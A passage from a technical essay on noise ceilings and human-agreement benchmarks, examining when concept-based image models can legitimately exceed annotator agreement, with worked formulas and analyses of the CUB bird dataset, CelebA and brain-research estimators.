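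This model uses a proxy cue, a feature that predicts the label but that a person wouldn't accept as evidence for the concept. It matches a single annotator 79.4% of the time (0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.15), while two annotators match each other 74.5% of the time. It matches the majority of five annotators 89.8% of the time, which is above the leave-one-out agreement and both versions of U. On a test set of 5,794 photographs, the size of the bird dataset's, the confidence that it beats the average annotator could reach about 99% with the lower version of U. The certificate would be correct, because the model is right about curved beaks more often than the annotators are.

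A second model that does examine every beak, but is right only 80% of the time because its vision is poor, would match a single annotator 71.0% of the time. It would fail the comparison that the first model passed.

The general rule is simple. If *a* is the annotators' accuracy and *m* is the model's, and all the errors are independent, then

(model's agreement with one annotator) − (pairwise agreement) = (*m* − *a*)(2*a* − 1)

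If annotators are right more than half the time, the second bracket is positive. The model then agrees with a single annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other exactly when *m* is greater than *a*, whatever evidence the model uses.

Averaging stops being an explanation when *a* is one half, because the formula then gives a difference of zero for every model, however accurate. Wu and colleagues' two annotators are close to this case for high cheekbones, so averaging out the independent errors of people like them could not have produced the classifiers' high scores on CelebA.

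For the birds, averaging explains how a model could exceed human agreement, whether it detects beaks or water. If a beak detector and a water detector are both right 92% of the time, their expected agreement with the annotators is the same under these assumptions. But they get different photographs wrong. The beak detector might fail on blurred beaks, while the water detector fails on every curved-beaked bird standing on dry land.

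## The case for computing the ceiling first

According to the third view, nobody can judge whether a high concept accuracy is suspicious without first computing the noise ceiling, the best score any model could expect against the labels in question. A score between pairwise agreement and the ceiling needs no special explanation, but a score well above a correct ceiling does, because a legitimate score should be that high only by luck. Inoshita's automatic warning is based on the same reasoning.

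The ceiling is hard to compute because a dataset has one ceiling for single annotators' labels and higher ones for an average or a majority vote, and researchers have to estimate each from a limited number of labels. Neuroscientists have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years.

### Noise ceilings in brain research

If someone looks at the same photograph twice in a brain scanner, the two recordings will differ. Some of the difference comes from the scanner and some from brain activity that has nothing to do with the photograph. A model that receives only the photograph can't predict either, so even a perfect model of vision would score below 1. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) explain that this ceiling lets researchers judge a model by how much of the explainable variation it accounts for, rather than by its raw score.

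The usual way to put lower and upper bounds on the ceiling comes from *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014). To compare a model with a brain, the method makes a table for each person in the experiment, recording how much their brain activity differs between every pair of images. The model produces its own table, and its score is the average correlation between that table and each person's.

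The noise ceiling is the score that the true model would get, but nobody knows the true model. Nili and colleagues therefore calculate one number that should be too high and another that should be too low. For the upper bound, when the score is a rank correlation of the usual (Spearman) kind, the steps are:

1. Replace the values in each person's table with their ranks.
2. Average the tables of all the people.
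3. Correlate this average with each person's table, and take the mean of the correlations.

No table could match these people better than the average of their ranked tables. After ranking, a higher correlation between two tables means a smaller squared distance between them, and the average has the smallest total squared distance to all the tables. But the average also contains some of each person's noise, which helps it match that person. The true model doesn't contain this noise, so this estimate of the ceiling is too high.

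The lower bound is computed the same way, except that each person's table is compared with the average of everyone else's, which is called leave-one-out agreement. A person's own noise no longer raises their score, but the average still contains some noise because it comes from a limited number of people. The true model has no noise, so the lower bound underestimates its score. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) describes the two bounds as the scores of an overly flexible model, first on the data used to fit it and then on held-out data.

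Suppose any two people's tables correlate at 0.5 and their noise is independent. The true model would then correlate at 0.71 with each person, and the bounds would be as follows.

| People | Lower bound | True model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The correlation between two people is 0.5, which is below the lower bound in every row. With three people, a model that scored 0.65 would beat both pairwise and leave-one-out agreement but still be worse than the true model.

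Nili and colleagues use the ceiling to decide what to do next. If the best model is below it, researchers should look for a better model. If the best model reaches it and the ceiling is far below 1, they need better data, because the existing data can no longer expose the model's faults. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* similarly says that a model close to the ceiling can't be statistically rejected, which doesn't prove that the model is right.

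The method also applies to human judgements. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) calculated both bounds from participants' ranked judgements of how similar faces were. Each model made the same predictions for everyone who saw the same faces, so it could not match all of them when they disagreed. A concept-based model that gives one answer per photograph has the same limitation.

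### Ratings and the square root

Some datasets have annotators rate a concept on a scale, such as how curved a beak is from 1 to 7. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a true value for the image and an independent error. Let *r* be the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from the true values. This is also the correlation we would expect between two raters. Averaging *k* ratings keeps the variation in the true values and divides the variation due to error by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

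R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman-Brown formula gives *R*, the correlation we would expect between two average ratings, each from a different group of *k* raters. Errors in both averages lower that correlation. A model that predicted the true values exactly would correlate with the average at √R, the noise ceiling, because only the average would contain errors. Another human rater does make errors, so their ratings would correlate with the average at √r × √R, where *r* is the correlation between two individual raters.

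With *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 5, *R* is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. The ceiling is 0.91, while another rater correlates with the average at only 0.65 and two raters correlate with each other at 0.5. A model that scored 0.8 would be far above both human figures and still have room to improve. In general, the ceiling is 1/√*r* times another rater's score, so the ratio between them grows as raters become less consistent.

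It is easy to forget the square root, and Maier and colleagues list this among the common mistakes. Anyone who took 0.83 as the ceiling in this example would think that a model with a correlation of 0.87 had done the impossible. (If the score is R², the share of variance explained, the square root should be left out.)

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. People rated how safe the places in images looked, with an average of 7.4 ratings per image. They disagreed so much that the reliability of a single rating was 0.138. The model's predictions correlated at 0.262 with the average rating of each image, nearly twice the 0.138 we would expect between two raters. But the ceiling on the model's correlation was 0.737, so it reached only about 35% of the ceiling.

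By the formula above, another human rater would correlate with the average at about 0.27, slightly better than the model. The model's correlation with single ratings was 0.125, slightly below the human figure of 0.138. The model seems to be ahead of people only if we compare its correlation with the average to the agreement between two individual raters.

Research on automated essay marking has made this comparison for years. It usually measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones, and often treats the agreement between two human markers as the limit. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives a theoretical ceiling and shows that human agreement is generally below it, because the software learns to predict the average of two markers' scores, which is less noisy than either score alone. The study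 also defines a "human-like" ceiling between the two, as a target for software that already agrees with the markers better than they agree with each other. All three values move further apart as the markers become noisier.

### A ceiling for yes-or-no labels

Most concept labels are yes-or-no, and researchers usually score them by the share that match. Pairwise agreement also sets a limit on this score, though the two aren't equal. The standard starting point, which Inoshita also uses, is that if a share *m* of all potential annotators would choose the more popular answer for an image, the best model matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability *m*. The remaining steps are original to this account.

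Two randomly chosen annotators agree about the image with probability

a = m² + (1 − m)²

Solving this for *m* gives

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Let *A* be the average of *a* over all the images. Because a square root curve bends downwards, the average of several square roots is never greater than the square root of their average. Therefore, over the whole dataset,

best expected match with a new annotator ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

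The best model's lead over pairwise agreement on a single image is *m* − *a*, which equals (2*m* − 1)(1 − *m*). This lead is zero when the annotators are unanimous or evenly split, and it reaches its maximum of 0.125 at *m* = 0.75. The average lead over many images cannot exceed the largest lead on any one image, so no model's expected score against single annotators can exceed pairwise agreement by more than 12.5 points.

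| Pairwise agreement | Highest possible ceiling | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| 55% | 65.8% | 10.8 points |
| 62.5% | 75.0% | 12.5 points |
| 74.5% | 85.0% | 10.5 points |
| 80% | 88.7% | 8.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |

The row for 74.5% reproduces the earlier example of annotators who make independent errors. Every photograph in that example is equally hard, so the ceiling is as high as the formula allows. The ceiling is lower if some images are harder than others. For example, when pairwise agreement is 75%, the ceiling is 85.4% if every image splits the annotators about 85 to 15. If the annotators are unanimous on half the images and evenly split on the other half, the ceiling is 75%, and no model can beat pairwise agreement. Pairwise agreement is the same in both cases, so the formula gives only the highest value the ceiling could have.

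The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The annotators in the test are exchangeable with those whose agreement was measured. They come from the same population, follow the same instructions and label each image independently.
- They are also new, in the sense that the model hasn't learned from their labels for the test images.
- The model sees only the image. It has no information about who labelled it.
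- *A* is the agreement rate of the whole population. A rate estimated from a few pairs of annotators may be wrong, and a model can also exceed the bound by luck on a small test set.

The assumptions fail for the faces in CelebA. Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 51.0% of images for "pointy nose" and 53.4% for "oval face", which gives ceilings of 57.1% and 63.0%. The 2025 network scored well above both, but so would a rule that always answers "absent". That rule doesn't use the image, so it can't have exceeded the real ceiling. The labels must come from people whose standards differed from the two annotators', so the calculation doesn't apply.

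For "high cheekbones", the two annotators agreed on 48.8% of images. Exchangeable annotators must agree at least half the time on average, but the shortfall here is small enough to be chance. Their agreement gives a ceiling of about 50%, which would make the network's score of 86.6% impossible. A better ceiling for the network comes from the consistency of the company that supplied the labels. Its labels for high cheekbones matched in 93.2% of the pairs of duplicate pictures, which gives a ceiling of 96.5%, about ten points above the network's score. The true ceiling may be lower, because the same employee might have labelled both copies of a picture.

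The limit of 12.5 points applies only to scores against single annotators. If every image is like the nose that 70% of people would call pointy, two annotators agree 58% of the time, but the best possible model matches the majority of five annotators 83.7% of the time. A further annotator would match that majority only 63.5% of the time. The ceiling rises as the panel grows and approaches 100% as long as no image splits the population evenly. A lead of 25 points over pairwise agreement can therefore be normal if the model is scored against a consensus.

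Estimating *m* directly, as the share of annotators who gave the majority's answer for each image, instead of using the formula makes the ceiling too high when there are few annotators. Three people can't split evenly, so even if the population is divided exactly in half over an image, the larger share among three of them averages 75%. As with Nili and colleagues' upper bound, the bias arises because each annotator helps to choose the answer that they are then compared with. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias because each comparison involves two different people, so it is useful for calculating the limit even though it is a poor limit itself.

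### Two ceilings in language research

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested how well 11 language models reproduced human judgements in 20 datasets. Where several people had judged the same items, they estimated an upper bound with a method they credit to Nili and colleagues. They built an artificial participant from randomly drawn human answers and calculated how well it matched the aggregated answers of all the raters. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

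For a set of 52 machine-written recipes, the upper bound was a correlation of 0.65. GPT-4o scored 0.78, and two other models scored 0.66 and 0.67. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that the bounds are estimates and that models may exceed them.

However, the main reason may be a difference in scoring rather than estimation error. Nili and colleagues score a model against individual people, and no model can match those people better, on average, than their own average does. Bavaresco and colleagues score a model against the aggregated answers. For that score, the match between one person and the aggregate measures human performance but doesn't limit the model's score. In the example with *r* = 0.5 and five raters, each rater correlates at 0.77 with an average that includes them, while the ceiling is 0.91. The recipe raters had a chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.41. If we treat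 this as a rough value for *r*, three such raters would allow a correlation of about 0.82, so GPT-4o's 0.78 would be excellent but possible.

The bound can also be too high. In another dataset, Topical Chat, three people rated chatbot replies with an alpha of only 0.08, but the bound for their graded judgements was 0.56. If each pair of raters correlated at 0.08, each rater would correlate at about 0.62 with an average that included their own scores, but at only 0.11 with the average of the other two. So most of the 0.56 probably comes from including each rater's own scores in the average. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.26 is less than half the bound, but may still be higher than an outside rater's would have been. These estimates are rough because alpha also falls when raters use different parts of the scale, which doesn't affect a correlation.

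Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, distinguish human performance from the theoretical limit. They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given feature, such as "a chiseled jawline". Their dataset covers 316 features, with about 17 ratings for each feature and gender category. They compared the average ratings with those of 16 language models.

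Wan and colleagues calculate two reference values and call both ceilings. The first, leave-one-out agreement, represents a typical person. The second, the square root of a reliability coefficient called ICC(1,k), represents an ideal model that knows the true average for the whole population. It equals √R under the assumptions behind the Spearman-Brown formula. Only the second value limits a model, though they note that models may occasionally exceed either one because of sampling noise.

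The models' correlations for women and non-binary people were around or above the leave-one-out value. This only means that the models predict the average rating about as well as a typical rater does, or somewhat better, but without the second ceiling it could be mistaken for superhuman performance. Raters were most consistent about women and least consistent about non-binary people, so a model can exceed the leave-one-out value for non-binary people with a weaker correlation. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, has correlations of 0.76 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.56 for non-binary people. Each rater gave only 55 ratings, or about 18 per category, so any one rater's leave-one-out correlation is very imprecise, although averaging over many raters reduces the problem.

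### Estimates that are too low

A model may also exceed an estimated ceiling because the estimate is too low. Maier and colleagues investigated when this happens in brain research. They used a general mathematical description of brain recordings to derive formulas for what four common estimators measure. Two estimate the ceiling for a model that predicts the average of several recordings, and two for a model that predicts single recordings. The results depend on whether the repeatable part of the response is the same in every recording.

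| Estimator | Method | Same response every time | Response varies between recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Correlate the averages of two halves of the recordings, then apply Spearman-Brown | Accurate | Too low |
| Across-trial variance | Subtract the estimated noise from the total variance | Accurate | Too low |
| Leave-one-out | Correlate one recording with the average of the others | Too low, but approaches the true ceiling | Too low, however many recordings there are |
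| Trial-to-mean | Correlate one recording with the average of all of them | Usually too high, but approaches the true ceiling | Also ends up too low |

These results are for long recordings. In short ones with a weak signal, random error can push the first two estimators upwards. When the response varies, the first two estimators' underestimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of recordings, but more recordings don't solve the problem for the last two.

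The variation matters because these models, called encoding models, are partly fitted to each person. They can learn a feature that is perfectly repeatable in one person's responses but absent from everyone else's. The average of other people can't predict that feature, so leave-one-out agreement counts it as noise. Suppose half of the repeatable variation in each person's responses is unique to them, and the true ceiling for a single recording is 0.80. With many people, leave-one-out agreement settles at about 0.57. A model that scores 0.70 is then well above the estimated ceiling but still below the true one.

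Maier and colleagues compared their formulas with simulated and real recordings, including scans of 16 people watching a 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock*. In simulations of similar scans, even the trial-to-mean estimate, which researchers often use as an upper bound, fell below the true ceiling once the data included about eight people. The real scans gave similar results, but the size of the error in them can't be measured because their true ceiling is unknown.

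A fifth estimator uses a fitted linear model to predict one person's recording from everyone else's, then extrapolates to an infinite number of people. Maier and colleagues could not derive a general formula for it. They argue that its estimates are too low because the extrapolated curve flattens too soon and the extrapolation doesn't account for the fitted model's errors. This may explain why published models so often exceed ceilings calculated this way.

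When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting a range. If a model scores 0.4 and the lower bound is 0.5, the model has captured between 40% of the achievable score (if the true ceiling is 1) and 80% (if it is 0.5).

Not all of this applies to concept labels. Maier and colleagues point out that methods that make a single prediction for everyone, like the one Nili and colleagues use, avoid the problem with leave-one-out and trial-to-mean agreement. A concept-based model that gives one answer per image would avoid it too, because it can't match two annotators with different standards at once. But if one annotator labelled most of the images, or the images contain clues to who labelled them, the model can learn individual annotators' standards. Its ceiling then depends on how consistently each annotator repeats their own labels. In most of Mozetič and colleagues'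 tweet collections, that consistency was far higher than the agreement between annotators, so a ceiling based on agreement could be much too low.

Errors that annotators share, by contrast, raise the estimated ceiling. Maier and colleagues show that noise common to several recordings raises every estimate, because the estimators can't distinguish it from a real response. In the earlier example, where a camera angle makes some straight beaks look curved to everyone, the formula for yes-or-no labels gives a ceiling of 95.1%, and a model has to repeat the annotators' shared mistake to come closest to it.

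### Proxies below the ceiling

A correct ceiling limits how well a model can predict labels from an image, whether the model uses the bird or the background. The imaginary model that predicted curved beaks from standing water scored below the ceiling against both a single annotator and the majority of five, so neither score would prompt anyone to investigate.

Dividing scores by the ceiling makes them easier to compare between datasets, but it doesn't correct for confounds. The water detector reaches 93% of the ceiling for a single annotator, while the model that examined every beak, but with poor vision, reaches only 84%. In brain research, too, simple confounds can account for part of a model's score, even when researchers calculate the ceiling carefully.

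In Nili and colleagues' own simulation, some incorrect models reached the noise ceiling. They simulated brain data for 12 people from a known true model, in which images differed both between and within categories. When they scored models with Spearman's rank correlation, a common measure, two models that mostly captured the categories scored significantly higher than the true model, and all three were within the range of the noise ceiling. With Kendall's tau-a, a rank correlation that gives less credit for predicting that many pairs are equally similar, only the true model reached the ceiling.

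## Do the labels describe the image or its class?

In Nili and colleagues' simulation, incorrect models reached the noise ceiling by capturing little more than the categories of the images. A concept-based model could do the same with birds. Most crows have black wings, so a model that recognises crows can predict the label "black wing" without examining the wing. If hardly any birds in a dataset have a certain feature, a model can also score well by never predicting it. Neither shortcut depends on averaging out annotators' mistakes, so the effect of each has to be calculated separately.

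### Base rates and class priors

Suppose a concept is present in 10% of the photographs in a collection, and each annotator independently mislabels 10% of the collection. Two annotators agree on 82% of the photographs (0.9² + 0.1²). Each answers "present" for 18%, so they would agree on 70.5% by chance, and their kappa is 0.39. The table compares another annotator with a rule that always answers "absent".

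| | Correct | Match with one annotator | Match with majority of five | Kappa with one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 90% | 82% | 89.3% | 0.39 |
| Always "absent" | 90% | 82% | 89.3% | 0 |

The rule scores the same as a person on every measure except kappa, and its score against the majority is seven points higher than the annotators' pairwise agreement.

When the concept is rarer, the rule does better than a further annotator would. If only 5% of the photographs have the concept and annotators still err on 10%, the rule matches a single annotator 86% of the time and the majority of five 94.2% of the time. A further annotator would match that majority about five percentage points less often. The rule would even pass Xu and colleagues' test for being more accurate than the average annotator, and that result would be correct, since the rule is right 95% of the time and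 the annotators 90%.

Kappa exposes this rule, but it does not correct for the class prior, which is how often a concept is labelled "present" within a class. Suppose annotators mark "black wing" in 90% of photographs for half the species and 10% for the other half, and that their answers vary at random within each species. Two annotators then agree 82% of the time. A model that recognises the species and always gives the usual answer for it matches either annotator 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.8. Within any one species, though, its kappa is 0, because it gives the same answer for every photograph, whatever the wing looks like.

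### From one crowdworker to one label per species

The class prior is strongest in the bird dataset. According to *CUB 200 2011*, the technical report that introduced the dataset, its creators took the species names from an online field guide and searched for photographs on Flickr. Several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then checked each photograph, but only one worker per photograph labelled its 312 attributes. The attributes are divided into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers also rated their certainty, with a separate value for parts that were not visible.

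Koh and colleagues replaced these instance-level labels with class-level ones by taking a majority vote within each species. A species has about 59 photographs on average, so one careless worker has almost no influence on the result. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species after the vote, because it had too few examples to learn from. This left 112 of the 312 attributes.

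Each attribute had its own vote, so a species could lose a feature that everybody saw. Suppose 45% of workers called a species' belly red, 40% called it rufous and the rest chose something else. No colour has a majority, so every photograph of that species gets the label "absent" for every belly colour. The filter also removes attributes that people see. When Collins and colleagues had people relabel some of the photographs with probabilities, the annotators gave substantial probability to attributes that the filter discards.

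After this processing, every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels, so a model's score against them cannot show that it distinguishes a black tern with a visible wing from one whose wing is hidden. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. They call it mostly true for this dataset, with exceptions where part of the bird is hidden or where appearance depends on sex or age.

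### What the 82% measures

CUB has no true rate of agreement between annotators, so any claim that a model has beaten human agreement on it must be based on some other figure.

The closest figure to leave-one-out agreement is the 82% match that Saralajew and colleagues report between workers' labels and species labels. The two measures are similar because each worker supplied only one of the 59 or so labels in the vote, but the other labels describe different birds. The 82% therefore reflects both workers' mistakes and real differences between a photograph and its species.

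It is also less impressive than it sounds. Answering "absent" every time would match about 80% of the species labels, only two points less than people who had looked at the bird. (Koh and colleagues put the imbalance between "present" and "absent" at about one to nine for the average concept, but an average of ratios gives the rarest concepts extra weight.)

A fairer measure needs the full breakdown, which we can estimate from Saralajew and colleagues' figures. They report that in 64–65% of the mismatches, the worker marked a concept that is "absent" for the species. The counts per 100 labels are roughly as follows.

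| | Worker marked the concept | Worker did not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Species label "present" | 14 | 6 |
| Species label "absent" | 12 | 68 |

Only a little over half of the concepts that workers marked in a photograph are on the list for its species. The kappa between workers and species labels is about 0.49, and the F1 is about 0.60. Koh and colleagues' models have an F1 of 0.92 against the species labels, and their accuracy implies a kappa of about 0.90. The gap remains after correcting for base rates, so base rates alone cannot explain why the models match the species labels so much better than the workers do.

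F1 also has a trivial strategy, which is to always answer "present". In Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, labelled the same 112 concepts for CUB birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Its average recall was 0.92, its precision 0.21 and its F1 0.31. If a fifth of the labels are "present", always answering "present" gives an F1 of about 0.33. Kim and colleagues caution that the labels they scored LLaVA against may not be completely accurate after Koh and colleagues' processing. Some of LLaVA's apparent false positives could be features that are visible in the photograph but were marked absent by majority vote, though with such low precision most are probably errors.

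Saralajew and colleagues' concept bottleneck model had a concept accuracy of about 95% on species labels and 80% on workers' labels. They also trained a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept internally by a list of numbers instead of one score, and its accuracies were almost the same. By the estimate above, workers marked about a quarter of the concepts as present, so always answering "absent" would match about 75% of their labels.

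Saralajew and colleagues also report AUC, the probability that a photograph with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The two models reached 89–90% on species labels but only 64–67% on workers' labels. A third model, which could use only small patches of the photograph, had the lowest accuracy (75%) but the highest AUC (70%) on workers' labels, so ranking the models by accuracy would put last the one that best separates present concepts from absent ones.

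### Looking the concepts up

Suppose a model recognises the species and then copies that species' 112 labels from a table. Whenever it has the right species, all of its concept predictions are correct. When it has the wrong species, it still gets every label that the two species share. If *s* is the share of photographs for which it names the right species and *q* is the share of labels that a mistaken species has in common with the right one, then

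concept accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

With a species accuracy of 75% and an assumed *q* of 80%, the concept accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 95%. Nobody seems to have measured *q*, but 80% is a cautious guess. If a fifth of all labels are "present", two species chosen at random would share at least 68% of their labels, and models usually confuse species that look alike, which should share more. Even if *q* were 68%, the table would give a concept accuracy of 92%.

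The same formula shows what *q* would have to be for a table to reproduce the published results.

| Model | Right species | Concept accuracy | Required *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, parts trained together | 80.1% | 96.9% | 84% |
| Koh and colleagues, parts trained in sequence | 75.7% | 96.6% | 86% |
| Saralajew and colleagues, concept bottleneck | 72.6% | 94.8% | 81% |
| Saralajew and colleagues, concept embedding | 76.9% | 94.9% | 78% |

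All four values are plausible for birds that a model could mistake for each other. So class priors alone are enough to produce the score, though base rates are not.

Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network only to name the species, which it did with 82.5% accuracy. A linear formula applied to its internal activity predicted the concept labels with 90.7% accuracy, compared with about 97% for the bottleneck models, and they present this difference as an advantage of bottleneck models. But a user could have looked up the ordinary network's predicted species in the table. With *q* at 80%, that gives 96.5% accuracy, almost the same as the bottleneck models.

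A further result from Saralajew and colleagues suggests that the models partly work like a table, which the score alone does not show. For each photograph, they compared the concept embedding model's 112 answers with the lists for all 200 species. The answers differed from the nearest list by 3.9 concepts on average, whereas a worker's labels differ from the list for the bird's own species by about 20. The nearest list belonged to the right species for 70.5% of the photographs.

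The model's mistakes seem to come in groups that fit another species, as they would if it mistook the bird for that species and gave that species' features. With an accuracy of 95%, it gets between five and six concepts wrong per photograph. If these mistakes were scattered at random, its answers would usually still be closest to the right species' list, because most lists differ from one another by far more than that. But for nearly 30% of the photographs, its answers were closer to another species' list. However, some species may have nearly identical lists, and a blurred photograph could cause several related mistakes in a model that does examine each part.

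The names of the concepts may not matter either. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the concepts in one recent design with random words, and on CUB the model classified birds as accurately as a network with no bottleneck. The paper's explanation is that learning a concept labeled as present only in images of one class is nearly the same as learning the class. Koh and colleagues' filter excludes such concepts, since it keeps only those present in at least ten species. But eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 classes, so their 112 concepts are more than enough to encode 200 species.

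Two experiments on the birds show how completely the labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) replaced every predicted concept with the label chosen by vote for the species, and the errors in naming the species fell to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concept labels from experts, correcting every concept still left an error rate of about 29%. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the workers' labels for each bird photograph instead of the vote. The best of the three types, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5% of the time. Both bird experiments used the same photographs and the same 112 concepts, so replacing the workers' labels with the vote is what makes perfect identification possible.

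Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a rough reference for how much the annotated concepts reveal about the species, not as a limit, and note that concept-based models often exceed 70%. A yes-or-no label discards shades and proportions that a model could detect, and the workers' mistakes make the species harder to classify. A model that predicted the same 112 features more reliably than the workers labeled them could identify more species without any shortcut. We don't know how many more, so the gap between 37.5% and 70% does not measure how much of the species information bypasses the concepts.

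Labels that depend on the class also occur in medicine. The knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used have concept labels for each image, and two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different labels. But radiologists assessed most of the concepts only in people who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, their dataset has zeros for these concepts, on the assumption that the features were absent. A model can predict those zeros by recognising a healthy joint, even if it can't detect a bone spur.

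### Does a score above 82% require the species?

Saralajew and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the 82%. They argue that a model that followed the evidence in each photograph would match the species labels only about that often, so a model can score much higher only by using cues to the species to predict concepts that are typical of it but not visible.

This treats the workers' labels as what a correct observer would report, which they are not. Suppose workers make mistakes on a share *e* of the labels, independently of whether the bird is typical of its species. If *t* is the rate at which a perfect observer of the photographs would match the species labels, then 0.82 = *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*, which gives

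*t* = (0.82 − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

| Workers' error rate | Perfect observer's match with species labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82.0% |
| 5% | 85.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% |
| 15% | 95.7% |
| 18% | 100% |

The 82% limit for a model that only reports what it sees assumes that the workers never erred, which nobody believes. For such a model to reach 95%, the workers would have to be wrong on about 14% of the labels, or 16 of the 112 concepts per photograph. A worker who picks rufous instead of red can get two labels wrong, so 16 wrong labels could come from as few as eight bad choices in the 28 groups. That many errors is conceivable for untrained people choosing among 15 belly colours. But hidden parts and unusual plumage together could then account for only 5% of the labels, and the model would have to make no mistakes of its own.

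The assumption of independence may also be wrong. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, but the worker marked features of the body and tail. If such guesses tend to fit the species, they raise the 82%, and a perfect observer would match the species labels less often than the table suggests.

Hidden parts cannot explain most of the mismatch. When a typical feature is out of sight, the species label is "present" and the worker's label should be "absent", but only 35–36% of the mismatches have that combination. A model that matched the workers' labels on everything else and filled in all the missing features would match about 88% of the species labels. To reach 95%, it would also have to predict "absent" for most of the features that workers marked but the vote rejected. Some of those are real features of an unusual bird, which a model could leave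 out only by ignoring the photograph, but others are mistakes or near-synonyms such as red and rufous, which it could leave out while still using the photograph.

The certainty ratings do not show whether the labels describe the image or its class. Among the labels that workers gave with the highest certainty, about 55% of the total, the match rises only to 84%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural and not a result of uncertain labels. However, accuracy is a poor test of this because most species labels are "absent". A worker who cannot see the tail and marks nothing still matches about 80% of the species labels, so removing such labels could raise the average only slightly, whatever the cause of the mismatch. Workers can also be wrong about labels they gave with high certainty.

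The cross-tests in Saralajew and colleagues' appendix are more useful. They scored each model on the kind of label it had not learned from.

| | Scored on species labels | Scored on workers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, trained on species labels | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Concept embedding, trained on species labels | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained on workers' labels | 84.1% | 80.0% |
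| Concept embedding, trained on workers' labels | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| Workers themselves | about 82% | – |

The two models trained on workers' labels match the species labels 84% of the time, slightly more often than the workers do (82%). They were not trained on the result of the vote, so a model can outscore the workers without learning from species labels, probably because it does not reproduce every worker's mistakes. But this is weak evidence that the models judged the concepts from the photograph. Both also learned to name the species during training, and 84% is only about four points better than always answering "absent" and 11 points below the score that needs explaining.

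The strongest evidence for Saralajew and colleagues' conclusion is in the top two rows, where all the extra accuracy disappears when the labels are about the individual bird. The models with a concept accuracy of 95% correctly predict what a worker saw in a particular photograph about 81% of the time. A table of species labels, given the correct species and no photograph, would be right 82% of the time.

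A model trained on species labels could still have noticed when a bird was unusual. It departs from the species labels on about 5% of concepts. If those departures had nothing to do with what the worker saw, its score on workers' labels would be about 79%, and if the worker had agreed with all of them, it would be about 87%. The actual 81% is much closer to the lower figure. Even this small excess might not come from seeing unusual birds, since the concepts that differ between similar species may also be the ones that workers find hard to judge. (The figures are rounded, so a difference of one point should not carry much weight.)

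Given the base rates, the scores of 80–84% show less than the substantial consistency that Saralajew and colleagues infer between the two sets of labels. Models trained on species labels predict the workers' labels slightly better than models trained on the workers' labels themselves, so much of what a model can learn about the workers' answers seems to be available from the species.

A model can therefore score above 82% without using the species. It could reach 88% or 90% by detecting each feature more reliably than the workers did. A score of 95% is hard to reach that way, and the cross-tests make it unlikely that these models did. Neither the scores nor the cross-tests show which part of the photograph a prediction depends on. Saralajew and colleagues tested that separately by restricting and blurring the images.

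### Corrections to an individual bird

When labels describe a species rather than the individual photograph, correcting a model to match the photograph can make its prediction worse. Shin and colleagues give the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most of its CUB photographs but white ones in some. Majority voting labels them all "black". The model tends to predict black underparts even for the white-bellied birds, which helps it identify the species. A user who looks at the photograph and changes the answer to white may cause the model to name the wrong bird. For these photographs, a correction helps only if it replaces a true description with the majority label.

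Shin and colleagues point out that the same procedure could be unfair to people. If most of the physicians in a dataset were white and race were one of the concepts, a majority vote would label every physician as white. The model might then recognise an Asian physician's occupation only if it got their race wrong. Shin and colleagues call the example somewhat exaggerated, but it follows directly from how the vote works.

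Hidden parts cause a different problem. During training, Koh and colleagues labelled every crow "black wing", even when its wings were out of view. When they simulated a user's corrections, they set every concept that was not visible to "absent", to avoid giving the model information that was not in the photograph. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so the corrections should have changed nothing. The more concepts they corrected, the more often the model named the wrong species, until it made over seven times as many errors as with no corrections.

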